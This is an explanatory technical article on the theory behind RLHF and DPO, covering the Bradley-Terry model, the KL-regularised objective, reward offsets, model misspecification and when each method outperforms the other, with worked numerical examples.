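# Gaps between the theory and the code of preference-learning methods such as RLHF and DPO

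## What do the derivations of RLHF and DPO require?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on judgements about its responses. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training makes answers like the marked one more probable. Developers apply these methods after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, after further training on written examples of good answers.

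RLHF and DPO both follow from one short derivation. It starts from an objective that rewards good responses and penalises departures from the original model, and it solves exactly for the model that does best on that objective. The derivation holds only under several conditions, and training code often violates them by dropping a term that takes too much compute, estimating another from samples, or leaving the original model out of the calculation. A model trained this way can still be good, but its probabilities are harder to interpret, because only the derivation justifies reading a reward off them.

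### From human choices to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y|x), the probability that the model produces y given the prompt x. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for such a model.

The training data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which one the annotator preferred (the chosen response) and which not (the rejected response). Comparisons are easier to collect than numerical scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. People do not always agree on comparisons either. In *Training language models to follow instructions with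 human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the annotators hired to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

A label is therefore a chance event, and the theory needs a rule that turns the quality of two responses into the chance that one beats the other. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x,y) and assumes that

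P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number, here the difference between two rewards, into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The difference equals the log-odds of the preference, which is the logarithm of the probability that the first response is preferred divided by the probability that the second is. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

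An explicit reward model is a network that estimates r. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model that they had already trained on demonstrations. They removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over preference pairs of

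−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

To get more comparisons from each prompt, the team asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount (a reward offset) to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. This let the team shift the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

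Training the reward model is the first of RLHF's two stages. In the second, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in this early work, raises the probability of responses that score well. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts for the initial training on demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which used no human labels.

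Maximising the learned score alone gives poor results, so the second stage also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, πref. This is a frozen copy, usually of the model from which training starts. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the model within the range of text on which the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, it also helped define the task, because annotators judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

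That pipeline is still the template, but the labels now often come from a different source. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that in most popular datasets for DPO and related methods, a leading AI model rates the responses.

### The objective and its exact optimum

The second stage has a compact mathematical form, the KL-regularised objective. For one prompt x it is

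J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖πref),

where E is the average over responses that the model π itself produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly departures from the reference model count. The full objective averages J over prompts, and since the argument treats each prompt separately, one prompt is enough to follow it.

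Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the Stanford paper that introduced DPO, find the maximum in a few lines, following earlier work. The KL divergence is by definition the average of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) over the model's own responses. The reward is an average over the same responses, so the two merge into one:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))].

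Dividing by −β turns the search for a maximum into a search for the minimum of

E[log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β].

Now r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies πref in the denominator. The denominator πref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) is almost a probability distribution over responses. It has no negative values, but it does not add up to one. It adds up to the partition function,

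Z(x) = Σ πref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), with the sum running over every response y.

Dividing the denominator by Z(x), and subtracting log Z(x) outside to compensate, gives

E[log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x))] − log Z(x), where π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The average in this expression is the KL divergence between π and π*. Restoring the factor −β, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best π is the one that minimizes the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

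Each step depends on a condition. Merging the two averages requires the exact KL divergence; a different penalty, or an estimate with the wrong gradient, leads to a different optimum. The last step assumes that π can be any distribution, an assumption the appendix to the DPO paper describes as "a general non-parametric policy class". The reference model must also give every response a nonzero probability, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

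The formula for π* is not enough to train a model, because nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over all possible responses. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote 24-token continuations in their style experiments, which gives more than 10^112 possible responses to one prompt. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call the enumeration impractical for this reason. RLHF avoids computing the sum by sampling responses and improving the model step by step.

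### How the partition function cancels

DPO gets round it by algebra. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response, and the implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. The equation therefore splits the true reward into the implicit reward, which can be computed from the two models, and a reward offset, which involves the intractable sum but depends only on the prompt.

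Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards. For two responses to the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it vanishes:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x))).

The partition function cancels because the annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. If the responses answered different prompts, the difference between their partition functions would remain, and if the annotator rated a single response, its whole partition function would remain.

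The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, πθ, and chooses its parameters θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With y₁ the chosen and y₂ the rejected response, the DPO loss is the average over preference pairs of

−log σ(β log(πθ(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)) − β log(πθ(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x))).

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the explicit one. The code is short. For each response in a pair, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's. It then subtracts the rejected response's result from the chosen one's, multiplies by β and applies the logistic loss. Lambert adds that a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then keep that model out of memory. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory at once for classic RLHF and two for DPO.

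A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β σ(implicit reward of the rejected − implicit reward of the chosen). Pairs that the implicit reward misorders get the most weight, and pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin get almost none.

### Three responses worked in full

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The worst response is therefore the most likely one under the reference model. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r) gives the third column of figures below, which sums to Z, about 2.793. Dividing that column by Z gives π*, and the logarithm of π*/πref gives the implicit reward.

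| Response | πref | Reward r | πref × exp(r) | π* | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

Every implicit reward is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 1.027. The differences between responses are unchanged, with C still 1 above B and 2 above A. The implicit rewards therefore give the same choice probabilities as the true ones, 73% for C over B and 88% for C over A.

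The optimal policy π* scores higher on the objective than either the reference model or a policy that always answers C. The reference model has an average reward of 0.7 and no KL penalty, so it scores 0.7. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of log(1/0.2), or 1.609, which leaves 0.391. π* has an average reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323, which leaves 1.027. This is again log Z, as the formula for J requires.

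DPO reaches the same policy from labels alone. At the start πθ equals πref, so all implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose annotators compare A and C many times and choose C 88% of the time. The average loss on that pair is lowest, at about 0.365, when C's implicit reward is 2 higher than A's. With a smaller gap, the predicted share of choices for C is too low, and with a larger gap it is too high. Fitting all three pairs this way determines the reward gaps, and requiring the probabilities to sum to one then gives πθ = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), with no need to compute Z.

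### What the argument needs

The example assumed that labels were unlimited, that they followed the Bradley-Terry model, and that the trained model could produce any three probabilities, but none of these assumptions holds in real training.

When each pair of responses has few labels, the data can show a preference of 100% even though people's actual preference is weaker. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time and three of them vote, all three choose the better response in about half of such cases. With a single label, the observed preference is always 100%. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that no finite gap in reward gives a probability of 100%, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and its optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever the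 value of β. They argue that RLHF may suffer less because its separate reward model fits such data imperfectly and stops at finite scores, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

The comparisons must also connect the responses to one another. If no chain of comparisons links A to C, the labels don't determine the difference between their rewards. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies this connectivity and the size of the margins between responses as the factors that govern how efficiently a model learns.

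Collecting more labels does not help if the labels violate the Bradley-Terry rule. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the rule as a requirement that, for any three responses, the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A sum to zero. Circular preferences fail this test, and so do many preferences that give a consistent ranking. For example, if 73% of annotators prefer C to B and 73% prefer B to A, the log-odds are about 1 in each case, so the rule implies log-odds of about 2 for C over A, or 88%. If only 73% prefer C to A, the majority still ranks C above B and B above A, but no set of three rewards can reproduce all three percentages, however large the network.

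Pooling labels from different annotators can violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the annotators follow the model exactly, with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for responses A, B and C, and the other half guess. In the pooled labels, the log-odds are about 0.80 for B over A and 0.80 for C over B, but only 1.05 for C over A, where the model requires their sum, 1.60. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list differences between annotators among the common violations, along with cycles that arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. In such cases, fitting the model still returns the Bradley-Terry preferences closest to the real ones in KL divergence, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*.

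The derivation assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to responses, which no real model can do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that this requires a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt, whereas a transformer has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses. The true reward may therefore not be realizable, meaning that no setting of the parameters expresses it exactly as an implicit reward.

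The derivation does not need the further condition proposed in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), that π* must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The paper argues that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives where this condition fails, but no step of the substitution uses the inequality. If β is 10 in the example above, π* becomes (0.465, 0.308, 0.227). The worst response still has the highest probability, yet the implicit rewards of C and A differ by exactly 2, and given enough labels, DPO's loss is still lowest at that π*. Yang and colleagues have identified a case in which both methods share an optimum that a developer may not want.

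The table below lists the conditions that the argument does use, each with a common practice that breaks it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) are variants of DPO that Raheja and Pochhi compare. The pairing of a strong model with a weak one comes from Lambert's account of how the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, built their data.

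| The argument needs | In order to | Common practice that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Paired responses to one prompt | Cancel Z | Rating responses singly (KTO) |
| The reference model | Form the log-ratios | Leaving it out of the loss (SimPO, ORPO) |
| An unrestricted model class | Let πθ equal π* | Training a transformer with a limited number of parameters |
| Enough labels | Recover the true preference probabilities | Collecting one label for each pair |
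| Bradley-Terry labels | Turn reward differences into probabilities | Pooling annotators who disagree; always marking the stronger model's response as chosen (Olmo 3, SmolLM 3) |
| An exact KL term | Obtain π* as the optimum | Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens (reinforcement-learning code) |

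## What part of a reward can comparisons determine?

If every condition of the derivation holds and labels are unlimited, comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine all the differences in their rewards. They contain no information about the reward offset, which is the amount shared by the rewards of all responses to that prompt.

To see why, take any function f of the prompt alone and define a new reward, r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Both rewards predict the same labels, because f(x) cancels just as β log Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO. They also lead to the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) multiplies πref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response. It multiplies the partition function Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels:

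πref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) exp(f(x)/β) / (Z(x) exp(f(x)/β)) = π*(y|x).

Adding an offset f(x) that depends only on the prompt raises the KL-regularised objective by f(x) for every policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the offset changes neither the optimal policy nor the preference probabilities, for rankings as well as pairs. Annotators who rank nine responses to a prompt therefore reveal no more about its offset than annotators who compare two.

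An offset is harmless only if it is added once per response. *Parenting* (2019), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives an example in which an agent receives a reward at every step. The agent gets +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for an irreversible side effect, so a safe route earns more than an unsafe shortcut. Subtracting 1 at every step changes the totals to −5 for the shortcut and −6 for the safe route, which takes longer. The shortcut now earns more, but comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish the new reward from the original. RLHF usually avoids this problem because the reward model scores each whole response once.

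### The reward that DPO learns

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same label probabilities and the same optimal policy. Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) for some model π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

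The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class, leaving the implicit reward of π*. Because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the result stays in the class.

Among rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, at most one can be a DPO implicit reward. If the implicit rewards of two models π and π′ differed by f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. DPO therefore fixes the offset without any further rule. Substituting an implicit reward into the partition function gives the sum over responses of πref(y|x) × π(y|x)/πref(y|x), which is the sum of π(y|x), or 1. The implicit reward is the only member of its class with a partition function of 1.

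When DPO reaches the optimum, its implicit reward is r(x,y) − β log Z(x). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so β log Z(x) lies between their average reward and their highest reward, approaching the average when β is large and the highest when β is small. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang et al., 2024) treats this term as the value of the prompt. The implicit reward measures how far a response's reward is above or below that value, so it depends on what the reference model can already produce.

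### Two prompts compared

We can add to the earlier example, which had responses A, B and C, a second prompt whose responses D, E and F have rewards 3, 4 and 5. All three are better than C. The reference probabilities follow the same pattern as before, and β is still 1.

| Response | πref | Reward r | log Z(x) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.027 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1.027 | −0.027 |
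| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.027 | 0.973 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 4.027 | −1.027 |
| E | 0.3 | 4 | 4.027 | −0.027 |
| F | 0.2 | 5 | 4.027 | 0.973 |

The implicit reward is 2 higher for C than for D, although D is better by 1. More labels would not help, because annotators choose F over D and C over A at the same rate, 88% of the time.

The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model already answers the second prompt with F 90% of the time, and with D and E 5% of the time each. Then log Z is 4.922, and F's implicit reward falls to 0.078. F is still the best of the six responses, but there is little room to improve on the reference model for that prompt.

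### Which uses survive an unknown offset?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether data are sufficient for a purpose. The data are sufficient if any two rewards they cannot distinguish give the same result when used for that purpose. For comparisons within prompts, adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt must therefore not change the result.

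Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the ranking of responses to one prompt, the choice of the best of several samples, the predicted rate at which annotators prefer one response to another, or the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective. It also doesn't change the difference between two language models' average scores if both answer the same prompts, because each offset then enters both averages.

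Averages over different sets of prompts fail the test, since a difference between them may come entirely from the offsets. Discarding the prompts with the lowest average scores fails for the same reason, because it may select by offset rather than by the quality of the responses. Thresholds also fail. In the table, a rule that accepts only positive implicit rewards accepts C and rejects D and E. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward-model score is not a probability that the response is correct, and recommends an additional calibration step before using such scores to route requests or block unsafe answers.

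The median or minimum of several reward models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own offset, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. Suppose one of five models scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do. The minimum is then likely to be that model's score every time, so the other four have no influence. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the average of the five offsets is the same for every response to the prompt.

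The usual tests of reward models cannot detect any of this. According to *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), existing evaluations mainly measure how often a model scores the preferred response in a pair higher. The paper's own test uses the model's confidence in each preference, which also depends only on the difference between the two scores.

### How explicit reward models set their zero point

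An explicit reward model has an offset for every prompt, but the labels do not determine it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that comparisons identify only parameter changes that alter reward differences. For example, if one input to the final layer encodes only the prompt's topic, it adds the same amount to the scores of both responses, so the labels do not determine its weight.

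Developers set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper on summarizing Reddit posts, shifted the trained reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues likewise set the average score of their demonstrations to zero. The DPO paper describes this earlier work as making the average reward zero "for all x", which would require a separate shift for each prompt, but the two original papers describe a single average over the dataset. One shift cannot remove offsets that vary between prompts. If a reward model gives the responses to one prompt scores of 0, 1 and 2 and those to another 10, 11 and 12, subtracting the overall average leaves the gap of 10 between the prompts, whether or not it reflects a real difference in quality.

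Later methods act during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty proportional to

(r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))².

The penalty is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite, so for a single pair it fixes the offset without changing the difference. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) added a term that pulls each score towards zero, because scores fluctuated widely during training. This term limits the offset but also tends to shrink the differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists centring as a standard technique and notes that the open-source training library TRL has a setting that penalises average rewards other than zero.

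The same guide gives a formula that subtracts the average score of the current model's responses to the same prompt. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged and makes reinforcement learning more stable. Also dividing by the standard deviation can change the optimal policy, because it rescales the differences between scores. Similarly, according to the DPO paper, leaving out β log Z(x) does not change the optimum but can make gradient estimates very noisy.

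Some methods need to keep the reward's offset from affecting training. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term to the reward model's loss that favours or discourages rewards under which the best policy would score highly. Adding an offset to the reward changes that score but not the fit to the labels, so the term could grow without limit. The paper prevents this by holding the reward's average constant over a fixed distribution of responses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version that measures each policy's improvement over a fixed calibration policy, so the offset cancels.

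Centring makes scores easier to handle but adds no information about quality. Subtracting each prompt's average reward from its three rewards in the table gives −1, 0 and 1 for both prompts, and D still scores below C. *InfAlign* (2024) converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 that gives the response's rank among the reference model's answers. This removes the offset but also discards the size of the differences between scores.

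### Data that can fix the offset

A developer who needs a meaningful zero has to collect something other than comparisons within prompts. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the responses on offer. Their reward is the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything:

R(x,y) = log P(choose y) − log P(reject all).

A positive score means annotators are more likely to choose the response than to reject the whole set. The standard can still vary between prompts, since people may accept small errors in a story but not in a factual answer. In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, Rho and Lee used a calibrated threshold on this score to decide whether to return a response. This let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses than always returning the best of N. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already included a label for pairs in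 which neither response was valid, but its developers removed those pairs before training.

Careless sampling can reintroduce an offset. Suppose annotators see two responses, choose each 45% of the time and reject both 10% of the time. If a developer resamples the data to make all three outcomes equally common, every score drops by log(0.45/0.10), or about 1.5. By Rho and Lee's formula, a response that annotators would choose over rejection by odds of 4.5 to 1 then scores zero.

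Comparing responses to different prompts can also determine more of the reward. If such comparisons connect all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains unknown. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the theory does not restrict comparisons to one prompt. They also prove, under assumptions about how quality varies, that responses paired across prompts differ more in quality on average, which makes the labels more accurate. DPO cannot use these pairs directly, because the two prompts' partition functions do not cancel.

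The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover both remedies in a more general setting, where an agent moves through a sequence of states. Noisy comparisons between complete sequences, including sequences with different starting points, determine the total reward of each up to a single shared constant. If people can also compare a sequence with an empty one, whose total reward is zero, the comparisons determine the constant too, so the empty sequence plays the same part as the option to reject everything.

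### How much do the differences mean?

Comparisons can reveal more about reward differences than about the offset, but the inferred size of those differences depends on assumptions about the annotators. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If annotators always chose the better response, their labels would give only the order of the rewards. If they sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer as the difference in reward grows, the error rate indicates the size of that difference.

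The reward difference inferred from a preference percentage depends on the assumed form of the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% preference implies a reward difference 4.6 times as large as a 73% preference does. If the noise is Gaussian, an alternative that Sun and colleagues discuss, the ratio is 3.8.

They argue that this matters little because optimization only needs the right order, which is true for picking the best of several samples but not for the KL-regularised objective. If the rewards of A, B and C were 0, 1 and 8 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the order would be the same, but the optimal policy would choose C 99.8% of the time instead of 53%.

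How developers construct pairs can also determine the size of the differences in learned reward. A common recipe samples N responses and marks the best as chosen. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses a version in which the rejected response is an independent sample from the same model. Bradley-Terry training then recovers the right order, but the learned reward is the log-ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. With many possible responses and no ties, the reward difference between the best response and the median one is about (N − 1) log 2, which is 2.1 when N is 4 and 10.4 when N is 16, even though the responses and their true quality are the same.

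When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, no single set of reward differences is correct. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting differences then depend on which policy supplied the responses. In the earlier case, 73% of annotators prefer C to B, 73% B to A and 73% C to A. A policy that mostly writes B produces few pairs of C and A, so the fitted difference between C and A is close to 2. A policy that rarely writes B produces mostly pairs of C and A, so the difference is close to 1. If the misfit comes from groups of annotators with different tastes, pairs cannot reveal the mix of tastes either. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses.

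These results all assume unlimited data. Sun and colleagues note that a dataset typically compares each response only once, so the network must infer most reward differences from similar examples. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task on the same data, varying only the random seeds. On two tasks with preference data, summarization and dialogue, the models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. These were T5 models from 2023 with up to 3 billion parameters. More recently, Zang and colleagues tested open reward models on prompts and responses altered in ways that included typing errors and changes of style. They also found weaknesses that accuracy on unaltered pairs does not reveal.

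## Does DPO still match RLHF when the model and the data are limited?

DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same model if some setting of the parameters expresses the true reward exactly and the comparisons cover every response the model might write. Real models and datasets rarely meet either condition, so the two methods usually produce different models. RLHF often produces the better one, though its separate reward model adds errors that DPO avoids.

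### DPO projects the true reward onto what the model can express

A limited model cannot match every preference percentage at once, so training has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others. Gopalan and colleagues show how DPO settles this. Of all the implicit rewards that the model can express, DPO chooses the one that minimises

Σ n(y₁, y₂) × KL(true preference on the pair ‖ predicted preference on the pair),

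where n(y₁, y₂) is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. This amounts to projecting the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards, with the counts as weights. When the true reward belongs to that set, every term can be zero at once and the counts have no effect. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs the annotators happened to see, even if their labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

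The example has one prompt, three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ. The model gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability 1/3. Any change that makes the first response more likely relative to the third makes the second less likely relative to the third.

The implicit reward of the first response exceeds that of the third by βθ and that of the second by 2βθ. Let β be 1, and suppose almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Annotators choose the first 73% of the time, and DPO fits this by moving θ close to 1. The model now predicts that annotators prefer the first response to the second 88% of the time, but they actually prefer the second 73% of the time. The second response, which is the best, has become the least likely, and the average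 reward has dropped from 2 to 1.85.

The table gives the outcome for other mixes of comparisons, always with unlimited labels and β = 1.

| Training | θ | Probabilities | Average reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, first against third only | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
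| DPO, second against third only | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the exact reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

This error cannot occur in RLHF with an exact reward model. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so any policy that scores higher on the objective must have at least as high an average reward. A larger β reduces DPO's error but does not reverse it. At β = 10, the average reward is 1.97, still below 2. More labels and better optimization do not help either, since the example already assumes both are perfect.

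### AuxDPO, a repair for limited models

Gopalan and colleagues base their correction to DPO on the part of the reward that doesn't affect the RLHF solution. When β is large and the model stays close to the reference model, that solution depends on the reward only through the average of r(x,y) ∇log πref(y|x) over the reference model's responses, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters θ. Any part of the reward that contributes nothing to this average has no effect on the solution. DPO still adjusts θ to fit that part, which distorts the result.

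In the example, the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0. The true reward (2, 3, 1) is the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the model can express, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which does not affect RLHF because 2.5 × 1 + 2.5 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 0.

AuxDPO gives each training response an extra trainable number δ and adds it to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. A penalty, weighted by a coefficient λ, keeps the average of δ ∇log πref close to zero, so the δ values can absorb only the part of the reward that doesn't affect RLHF's result. In the example, they absorb (2.5, 2.5, 1), which leaves θ at −0.5/β and favours the best response. This holds for any mix of comparisons that connects all three responses.

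The penalty has to be soft. A large model has far more parameters than there are training responses, so the gradients are usually linearly independent, and then only δ = 0 makes the average exactly zero. A very large λ would therefore turn AuxDPO back into DPO.

The team tested AuxDPO on three small open models. In one experiment they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered its scores in biology, history and law. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead narrowed the gap between the two methods, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO beat DPO in both cases, but these results include no model trained with two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF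 solution.

### When is RLHF better, and when DPO?

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) allows both the reward model and the language model to be limited. It measures success by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward, and first assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
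|---|---|---|
| **Language model can express the optimal policy** | Same result | DPO at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If only the language model is limited, RLHF still learns the exact reward and then finds the best policy available. If only the reward model is limited, RLHF carries its errors into policy training, while DPO learns the optimal policy directly. If both models are limited but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well.

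Online DPO, which collects new labelled pairs from the current model during training, can do better than either method in that tied case. But Shi and colleagues prove that when only the language model is limited, RLHF can still do strictly better than online DPO, even if online DPO uses a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

They expect the language model to be the weaker of two same-sized networks because its task is harder. A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model has to choose the first token before the rest exists. Its probabilities must therefore reflect how good the likely continuations are, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. However, developers often make the reward model smaller, which works in DPO's favour. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language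 model.

The same difference matters when labels are scarce. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. From n comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of order k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n is large. DPO does worse because it learns the reward mixed with the reference model's expected continuations, and this mixture depends on all d features. The reward model has this advantage only when it is fitted with an estimator that searches for solutions with few features, which the standard Bradley-Terry loss does not do.

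Their experiments agree with the theory but are small. They used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and a dataset of safety preferences. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the language model's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers. When they cut the data from 9,000 comparisons towards 1,000, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward. They cite later work on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that also finds DPO worse at learning the reward.

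Training choices can limit a model as much as its architecture does. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove that DPO and RLHF can have different optima under any constraint on the policy, including those that early stopping and weight decay impose. In a simulation with three responses, the two methods agreed without weight decay but diverged as the researchers increased the same weight-decay penalty on both.

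### Probability can move to responses nobody compared

Even an unrestricted model can go wrong if the data leave out some responses. The DPO loss contains the two probabilities in a pair only as a ratio. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both by the same factor M therefore changes nothing:

β log(M π(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)) − β log(M π(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x)) = β log(π(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x)).

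The term β log M cancels for the same reason that the partition function did. Other responses take up whatever probability the pair loses.

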